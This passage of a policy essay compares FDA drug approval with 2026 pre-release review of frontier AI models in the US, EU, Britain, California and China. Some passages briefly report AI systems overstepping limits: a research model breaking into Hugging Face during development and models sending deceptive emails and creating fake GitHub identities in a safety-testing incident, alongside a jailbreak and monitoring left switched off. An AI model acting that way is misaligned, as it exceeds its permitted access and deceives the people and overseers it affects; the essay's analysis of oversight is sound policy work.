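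Substantial equivalence would be the most dangerous part to copy. A developer could argue that each model was only slightly more capable than the one before. If a regulator accepted a 10% increase in capability as equivalent every time, then after ten increases the newest model would be about 2.6 times as capable as the only one that had a full review.

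## What approval has cost and what it has prevented

Thalidomide birth defects are the best-known harm that US drug approval prevented. West German pharmacies sold the drug from 1957 to 1961, mostly without a prescription, and it caused birth defects in roughly 5,000 children there. The United States had more than four times as many births in those years, so at the West German rate it would have had about 20,000 cases. The FDA counted 17. Approval probably prevented fewer cases than this comparison suggests, because thalidomide sold unusually well in West Germany. Britain had nearly as many births as West Germany but far fewer cases.

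Kelsey blocked the drug under the 1938 safety law, so the case is good evidence for checking safety before sale, but not for making companies prove that a drug works.

### Drugs that failed late

Better evidence for that second requirement comes from the FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results*, which describes 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had encouraging phase II results but failed in phase III. Fourteen failed on effectiveness, one on safety and seven on both.

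RAPS lists Pfizer's torcetrapib among them. The drug raised "good" cholesterol, which doctors expected to prevent heart attacks. In a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 patients taking it with a standard cholesterol drug died, compared with 59 taking the standard drug alone. At that rate, a million users might have suffered about 4,500 extra deaths over roughly 18 months. Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drug semagacestat had toxic effects that its phase II study had missed.

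The FDA chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often late trials overturn early ones. Healio's *1 in 6 patients in phase 2 cancer trials receive therapies* (2025) reports more broadly that only one in six patients in these trials got a treatment the FDA later approved. But companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, and they would run some large trials even if the law didn't require them, because insurers and doctors want the results. The approval requirement therefore doesn't account for every failure, but it does stop companies from selling a drug while it is still being tested.

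### Would anyone have run the trials?

Daniel Carpenter and the law professor Amy Kapczynski argue that approval not only screens out bad products but also makes companies produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist. A company that could sell its product without a trial would often do better not to run one, because trials are expensive, competitors can learn from the results, and the results may show that the product is useless.

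American dietary supplements show what happens when makers don't have to prove that their products work. Millions of people were taking glucosamine for sore joints before the US government paid for a trial with 1,583 patients. In 2006 the researchers reported that glucosamine was no better than a placebo for the group as a whole.

Off-label prescribing allows a comparison within medicine between uses the FDA has approved and uses it has not. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that 73% of those uses had little or no scientific support. In 2017 the FDA worried that freer promotion of off-label uses would weaken companies' incentive to study them, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Universities and governments run some of the missing studies, but for most new drugs only the manufacturer has both the money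 and a reason to run the trial, and much of that reason is to get the licence.

### Peltzman's estimate

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the 1962 law had cost. From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year. From 1963 to 1970, they averaged 16.1.

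To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a statistical model in which companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

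Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have been any good. If advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors gained experience with it. He used that fall to estimate the money wasted on bad drugs, and compared this waste with the value of the good drugs that never appeared. He concluded that patients had lost as much as if the government had taxed their medicines at 5% to 10%.

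Peltzman's model rests on only 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs had also been falling before the law, from 63 in 1959 to a low of 27 just before Congress acted. In the model, changes in the market account for that fall, but anyone who doubts this could measure the later decline from 27, which would make it about 40% instead of 61%.

His comparison with Britain is more persuasive. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Britain is a reasonable control because it had begun checking safety by then but did not yet require proof of efficacy. Research productivity also fell in Britain, but by less, which suggests that the American law caused a large part, but not all, of the American decline.

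His valuation of the missing drugs is the weakest step. He assumes that doctors learn from experience which drugs work, yet the FDA's review of older drugs found about a third of them ineffective after years on sale. Doctors also prescribed encainide and flecainide without noticing that the drugs were killing patients. The article leaves out the law's effects on safety and the value of the knowledge that the new trials produced.

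Critics of the FDA dispute part of this. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) cites a 1983 research survey by Henry Grabowski and John Vernon, which found little support for the idea that the lost drugs were mostly marginal or ineffective. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that sales of new drugs held up no better after the FDA began certifying that the drugs worked. Peltzman was probably right that the 1962 law deprived patients of a substantial number of useful medicines, but the 5% to 10% figure deserves much less confidence.

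### The drug lag, and how it ended

Other researchers studied drugs that reached Americans later than Europeans. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell helped popularise the term "drug lag" in the early 1970s. According to a 1979 article republished by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the United States approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept becoming available in Britain. Wardell estimated that one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year.

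Such estimates multiply the benefit seen in trials by the number of patients who might have taken the drug. They are reasonable for a drug that turns out well, but a complete total must include the drugs that turned out badly. Practolol, a beta-blocker that went on sale in Britain in 1970, damaged some patients' eyes and caused a sometimes fatal abdominal disease. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975, and it was never sold in the United States.

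Slow review caused part of the lag, and more funding helped speed it up. After Congress introduced user fees in 1992, the FDA hired more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety could have caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. The gain looks real, even though Carpenter's work on deadlines suggests that rushed decisions caused some harm.

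But fees don't always speed up approval. In 2012, Congress introduced them for generic drugs, the cheap copies that other companies sell once a patent expires. According to Mulligan, the median approval time for generics then rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015.

### Most of the time goes on trials

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (1998) reported that the average time to approval rose from seven months before the 1962 law to 8.9 years in the early 1990s. The later figure includes years of human trials, while the earlier one covers only the FDA's handling of an application, but critics quote them as if they measured the same thing.

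A later Tufts study, published by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues in 2016, measured development time and review time separately. Drugs spent an average of 80.8 months in human trials and preparing the application, then 16 months in review. If the FDA had approved every drug on the day it received the application, patients would still have waited nearly seven years from the start of human trials.

| Stage | Time |
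|---|---|
| Human trials, up to the application | About 6.7 years on average |
| FDA review, standard new drug | Target of 12 months from submission |
| FDA review, priority new drug | Target of 8 months from submission |
| EMA assessment and Commission decision | Usually a little over a year |
| EFSA opinion on a novel food | 9 months on paper, often 2 years or more with questions |
| EU authorisation of a modified crop | Nearly 5 years on average, 1996–2015 |

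The FDA's targets here are two months longer than the ten and six months it usually quotes, because for new active ingredients it starts counting 60 days after submission. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that from 2011 to 2015 the FDA took a median of 306 days to review a new medicine and the EMA took 383. By then Americans usually got new drugs first.

The Covid-19 vaccines showed how fast both stages could go. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July 2020, announced that the vaccine worked on 9 November and applied to the FDA on 20 November. Britain authorised it on 2 December, the United States on 11 December and the EU on 21 December. The trial finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease. Mulligan calculates that accelerating the vaccines had "unprecedented net benefits", and argues that the harm from waiting should include the harm people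 do to themselves with unproven remedies while they wait.

### What a new drug costs

DiMasi's team at Tufts, whose centre takes money from drug companies, estimated that developing one approved drug costs $2.6 billion, using confidential data from ten large firms. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of about $1 billion, using public financial filings that covered more small companies.

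Both calculations add the cost of failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a company spends $50 million on each candidate and one in eight succeeds:

- Spending per approved drug: $50 million × 8 = $400 million
- With five years' return at 10.5% a year: $400 million × 1.105^5 ≈ $659 million

The cost of waiting makes up more than a third of the total. Shortening the review by six months would cut it to about $627 million. That is a useful saving, but the company would gain much more by dropping failures sooner.

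Both estimates include some trials that a careful company would run even if approval weren't required. Nobody knows how many, so neither estimate measures what approval costs, although people often use them that way. The FDA's $4.7 million review fee is a tiny part of the total.

### Barriers and trust

A fixed cost falls hardest on small companies and small markets. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had made small firms much less successful at developing new drugs. Large firms suffered less, and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. Trials cost about as much for a drug with a thousand potential users as for one with a million, which discouraged work on rare diseases until Congress added special incentives in 1983.

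Approval is still a barrier for small companies, but it often affects whether they finish a drug more than whether they invent one. Many now discover a drug, test it with investors' money and then sell or license it to a larger firm. The FDA also waives the application fee for a small company's first drug.

Generic drugs show how approval can both protect incumbents and create trust. They fill about 90% of American prescriptions, and patients take them without knowing who made them because the FDA has checked that each copy matches the original. Without that check, many patients would probably pay more for a familiar brand. But each manufacturer needs its own approval, and in 2015 almost a quarter of the markets with any generic had only one generic manufacturer. Mulligan cites FDA figures showing that a single generic sold for only 6% less than the brand, while the discount rose to 48% with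 two generics and 56% with three.

In 2017 the FDA began giving priority to generic versions of drugs with few competitors. Monthly generic approvals rose from 54 to 73, and over two years drug prices fell by 1.5% relative to other consumer prices, after rising by 3.7% in the previous two. Drug prices then fell faster while approvals slowed, so competition was not the only cause. Even so, Mulligan's figures suggest that a regulator can considerably reduce the damage to competition without lowering its standards.

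The cost of review would also weigh more heavily on small AI developers. A $5 million review would add 0.5% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 50% to the cost of a $10 million model. Exempting less capable models would spare most small developers this expense. A licence might also help a little-known developer sell to a hospital or bank that would otherwise trust only the largest companies.

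### A year's review and a seven-week product cycle

On 18 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, it would release about 30 models in the 12 months the FDA allows to review a standard new drug. If every model had a review that long, customers would be using products far behind those already in the developer's laboratory.

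But counting releases exaggerates how many full reviews a regulator would need. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index, one point above Google's previous model, and cost about 17% less per task. That looks more like a new version of an approved drug than a new drug. A short check might be enough, provided the regulator also tracked the total change since the last full review.

AI tests can also be much quicker than drug trials, because nobody has to wait five years to see whether patients survive. The UK AI Security Institute ran its Zero Energy tests in four days, although it had spent five months building the simulated network. If the regulator prepared its tests before the developer finished the model, the review could take only weeks. Trials with human novices would still be slow, so a regulator might have to rely on results from the previous model.

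### How long one country's check would hold

A country that makes its developers wait for approval can lose much of the protection if people can download an equally capable model from elsewhere. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

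Suppose an American regulator holds back a new closed model for review, starting on its planned release date, and a foreign open-weight model matches it 93 days later. A 30-day review would end 63 days before the foreign model came out. A 300-day review would end 207 days after, and during that time the law would bar Americans from using the domestic model even though criminals could get the same abilities from the foreign one.

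The gap depends on how researchers measure it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. All three estimates measure general ability. An open-weight model might match a closed one at office work and still be much worse at designing a virus, or the reverse. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

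The gap would not stay the same either if a regulator held models back. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy from or steal. The 207 days in the example could then shrink. The effect would be smaller if Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research, and nobody has measured how much they rely on American models.

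### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive explaining that it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its computers for later stages anyway, which outsiders can't easily determine.

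The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic paused one training run but not its research, so its staff can keep improving methods with the models they already have.

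The group also modelled a waiting period before companies use each new model for AI research:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate delays to superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait postponed ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are longer than the waits themselves because they add up over successive AI models, but they are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. During each wait, researchers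 would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

The forecasts measure only time, and they depend on assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development that nobody has yet been able to check. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights from theft, the delay could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. Kelsey's repeated requests for data delayed thalidomide by about a year, which mattered because doctors elsewhere discovered the birth defects in that time. A six-week AI review without new tests would only postpone the release.

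## How governments review AI models before release today

In 2026 the US government began examining some frontier models before their public release, although no law required developers to submit them. Anthropic prompted this in April by announcing that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. In May Kevin Hassett, who runs President Donald Trump's National Economic Council, compared the review then under discussion to the FDA's review of drugs, with companies releasing a model only after proving it safe. The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than that.

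### Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework. The test measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, designates a model that scores above a certain threshold as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

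The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from about 1 September, two months before the public.

The order does not let officials block a release, and it states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence. It also gives companies no rights enforceable in court. Because the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

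The government had looked at unreleased models before. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST, the standards institute, access to major new models before and after release. President Joe Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in focus since then from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. It also notes that a voluntary review could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. A government that collects the technical details of every leading model also becomes another target for foreign spies.

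### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Export controls normally restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, but American rules can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic would therefore have had to block every foreign national from using the models. It decided this was impossible and shut the models down for everyone.

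The government was reacting to another company's report of a jailbreak of Fable. Londoño (2026) notes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute commentary, that Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence, and no expert evaluation was reported. Anthropic negotiated privately to have the controls lifted. By mid-July the public could use Fable again, with new safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models.

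This was a withdrawal, since Fable was already on sale. A drug company can usually keep selling while it contests a withdrawal, as Makena's maker did. But if a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend its approval at once and must then offer the company a quick hearing. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Anthropic had to withdraw its products as quickly as phenformin's makers did, but it got no hearing.

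### Clearance for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it first released the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available quickly. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

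*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That motive is a plausible inference, but OpenAI's own account establishes that it in effect asked for permission and waited until it came. Unlike approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, the episode involved no legal requirement to run particular tests and no rule for judging the results.

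In July the administration was also considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea is based on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. The industry funds FINRA, but brokers who deal with the public have to join and follow its rules.

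### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The officials did not publish the framework, so outsiders learned about its contents from people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

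*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) pieces together an outline of the US government's private framework for reviewing models. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said that it did not clearly define either condition. Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the one they will launch. Officials from several agencies review the model. They keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access.

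A near-final version is the right one for testing safeguards, because earlier versions may not have them yet. But testing at that stage is too late to catch what a model does inside the company during development, which is when OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face. The limits on access might help a little if they apply to the developer's own staff, as Nolan thinks they may. They would then pause some internal use for up to a month, but only after the company had finished building the model.

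The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. This is the wrong priority, because a check before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. A voluntary American scheme would not have covered the Chinese developers that release the strongest open models, but it could have covered American developers. Some of them are unhappy about the exemption and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

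By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that the public still lacked. These included which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a company that joins may share its models with foreign governments. The rule on sharing could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' willingness to give it early access.

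### The accord of 29 September

Trump then turned to the companies themselves. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company that trains or deploys frontier models is to have:

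- internal controls, including monitoring to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways
- a team that keeps the controls working and fixes problems
- an independent outside body that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that makes sure the company corrects what the assessors find

According to *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report on 央广网, a Chinese state broadcaster's website, the companies also agreed to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to meet regularly to develop standards, but the agreement contains no penalties for breaking it.

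Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought outside assessors into their offices. The accord covers a company's controls in general and doesn't require a check on each new model, so a company could pass its audit in January and release an untested model in March.

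The agreement does leave room for something stronger, since its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, which would bring back July's idea in some form (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). In late October the task force was still working out how the government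 should deal with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Compared with the FDA

| | FDA, for a new drug | US government, for a frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order for the review, export controls for the June shutdown |
| Published criteria | Statute, regulations and guidance | None for the review; the cyber test is classified |
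| Scope | Every new drug, based on its intended use | Reportedly closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk |
| Deadline | Usually 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | Up to 30 days for the review, none for export controls |
| Stated reasons | Letter to the company listing what is wrong | None that explain to the public why Fable was unsafe or what made it safe again |
| Appeal | Hearing at the agency, then a federal court | No procedure in the order; Anthropic negotiated privately |
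| Publication of results | Reviews of approved drugs and, since 2025, many refusal letters | Officials may share assessments with developers but need not publish them |

The AI review's one advantage is its speed. OpenAI waited only 12 days for GPT-5.6. But a short time limit helps a company only if it binds the government, and the 30-day limit applies to a voluntary review. The export controls had no time limit.

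The lack of published criteria does the most practical damage. A drug company knows years ahead that it will need controlled trials, and it can ask the FDA whether its trial plan is adequate. An AI developer can't design tests to meet a standard it hasn't seen. Officials can reasonably keep the problems in a hacking test secret, but they could still publish the abilities they test for, the threshold score and its consequences.

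The limits on appeal are harder to fix within existing law. Most American export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts them from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency's decision in court. A company can still argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but unlike a drug company, it can't simply ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough.

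Londoño dislikes the FDA's process but thinks it would be better than this one. He says it ties decisions to specific risks on technical grounds and provides due process, predictability and oversight by Congress. He gives the FDA a little too much credit, given how its leaders behaved in 2025 and 2026. Yet the rules did help during that period in the dispute over Moderna's flu vaccine. Moderna had submitted a formal application and received a written refusal, which it could object to, and the FDA soon gave way.

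### The administration's case and its critics

According to the order, the United States leads in AI because its government refuses to burden companies with regulation, but the most advanced models raise security problems that agencies have to handle together. Trump made the economic argument on the day of the accord. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said, and he described the competition with China as a race with no second place. He thought the companies understood that they had to police themselves.

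This approach has some advantages. Congress had passed no law on frontier models when Mythos appeared, and writing one can take years, whereas the order took about two months. A voluntary scheme can also change as quickly as the models do. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need, including the freedom to work on safety. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

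The think tank objects that Trump took control of releases without clear authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. In theory, he could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic one, without telling anyone. He could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through. The worry is more concrete because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

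Free-market critics reached much the same conclusion. Londoño calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and believes companies that skip the voluntary tests should expect retaliation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, told Nolan that the administration seemed bound to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

The complaint deserves some weight because it comes from people who usually disagree about regulation, and they are right about secrecy and due process. It is less certain that the system amounts to licensing. The evidence is two cases within a month, a shutdown and a 12-day delay, and Trump later promised, on 29 September, that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for guardrails. But the export controls are still available, as every developer knows, and a licence that depends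 on an official's mood is just as worrying if it is rarely used.

The critics also want different things. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño also wants a law, but one that limits officials to significant risks and leaves most of the work to industry. He was friendlier to the September accord, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls a positive step in many ways. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge, not the national security establishment.

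Others think the government is doing too little. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the danger. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that developers should be trusted so much to police themselves after the summer's break-ins. The accord does little to resolve this concern, because internal controls don't help when a company leaves them switched off, as OpenAI did with its monitoring software.

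### What the EU requires before release

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers have further duties under the EU AI Act if their model has "systemic risk", which usually means it is above the Act's compute threshold. They must tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so the Commission can hear about a model before training ends. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft, report serious incidents, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.

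These duties are broad, and the Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must find another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which asks a developer to:

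1. write a framework that sets out, before the results are in, which levels of risk it would accept
2. examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation
3. bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified ones
4. decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and release the model only if it is
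5. send the EU's AI Office a report on all this by the time it releases the model

A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report at release and the full report up to 15 working days later. The Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

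The Commission's AI Office had few means of enforcing any of this in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and require access to a model, including its source code, so that it or outside experts can test it. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can review these decisions.

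AI developers in the EU do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. A developer can release a model the same day it submits its report, whereas the maker of a novel food cannot sell it until the EU authorises it. The developer also judges whether the risk is acceptable, and if the Commission disagrees, it has to build a case while people are already using the model. That may be tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, but not for open weights, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them.

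In other respects, the European system for AI is closer to the FDA's than the American system for AI is. It has a statute, public criteria, written duties and courts. The developer's report also resembles a small drug dossier, since it covers dangers named in advance and involves outside evaluators. A legislature that wanted to require approval before release could add a waiting period after the report and let the AI Office object during it, much as the FDA has 30 days to object to a drug trial. Giving the office enough skilled staff to read the reports in time would be harder.

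### Britain and the American states

Britain relies on voluntary testing. Its AI Security Institute has examined several developers' models before release, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it can't require access or stop a launch. According to Nolan, the testing incident the institute reported in August involved 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, including deceptive emails and fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

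California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the day they deploy a new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. OpenAI wants Congress to base a national framework on these laws and Illinois's SB 315, with CAISI as the main federal body for frontier AI safety.

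### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring permission before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

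In China, a company first assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial branch, along with its blocked keywords, test questions and rules for labelling training data. Officials there examine the file and try out the service, then pass the case to the national office. If that office is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and issues a number that the provider must display. Legally this is a filing, but companies treat it as a licence. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, after clearing the process.

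A technical document of February 2024 set out what to test, and a national standard largely took over its contents in November 2025. It lists 31 risks. The first group concerns what China calls core socialist values, and includes content that threatens state power or national unity as well as violence and pornography. The rest cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. These are the main pass marks in the 2024 document:

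| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test penalizes refusing too much, because a company could otherwise make a chatbot look safe by having it refuse anything sensitive. The questions the chatbot must answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't have it refuse every political question.

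A chatbot could meet the 90% pass mark while failing every question on three of the more serious risks. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of these risks. In a 2,000-question test with 50 questions on each, three risks make up 7.5% of the total, so a chatbot that answered all 150 of those questions unacceptably and the rest well would score about 92.5%. Officials who try the service themselves might notice, but the published standard would not require them to reject it. A regulator that copied this approach for dangerous abilities would need a separate pass mark for each danger, since good answers about discrimination do not offset help with a nerve agent.

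China's regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. An app that uses a model already on the list can go through a simpler registration with the local office, much like the EU's two-level system for pesticides. The requirement has not stopped Chinese companies from building models only about three months behind the best closed ones, which is useful evidence against the claim that any permission requirement would cripple an AI industry. It is much weaker evidence about the cost of reviewing models for dangerous abilities, because testing a chatbot's answers about politics is cheap and quick.

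China's test also mainly covers what a service tells its users. It doesn't measure whether a model can break into a network, deceive its developer or help a trained biologist, although a non-binding government framework of September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control. The measures exempt research, models that a company uses only internally, and services that people in mainland China can't use. They apply to services, not model weights, so a Chinese developer can publish a model for anyone to download without filing it first.

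## Proposed approval laws for frontier AI and the objections to them

Several U.S. proposals from 2026 would let officials stop a frontier model, but mostly after someone had found a danger. Requiring approval before release would be a much bigger change and would depend on conditions that drug regulators can take for granted.

### What an approval law would need

Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that make drug approval workable. A drug regulator knows what it is regulating, because a molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy. It knows which companies make drugs, and there are few enough of them to watch. It has established ways to measure the likely harms. A company would struggle to run a trial in secret, because hospitals, research funders and outside statisticians take part. It would also struggle to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale, because insurers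 won't pay for it.

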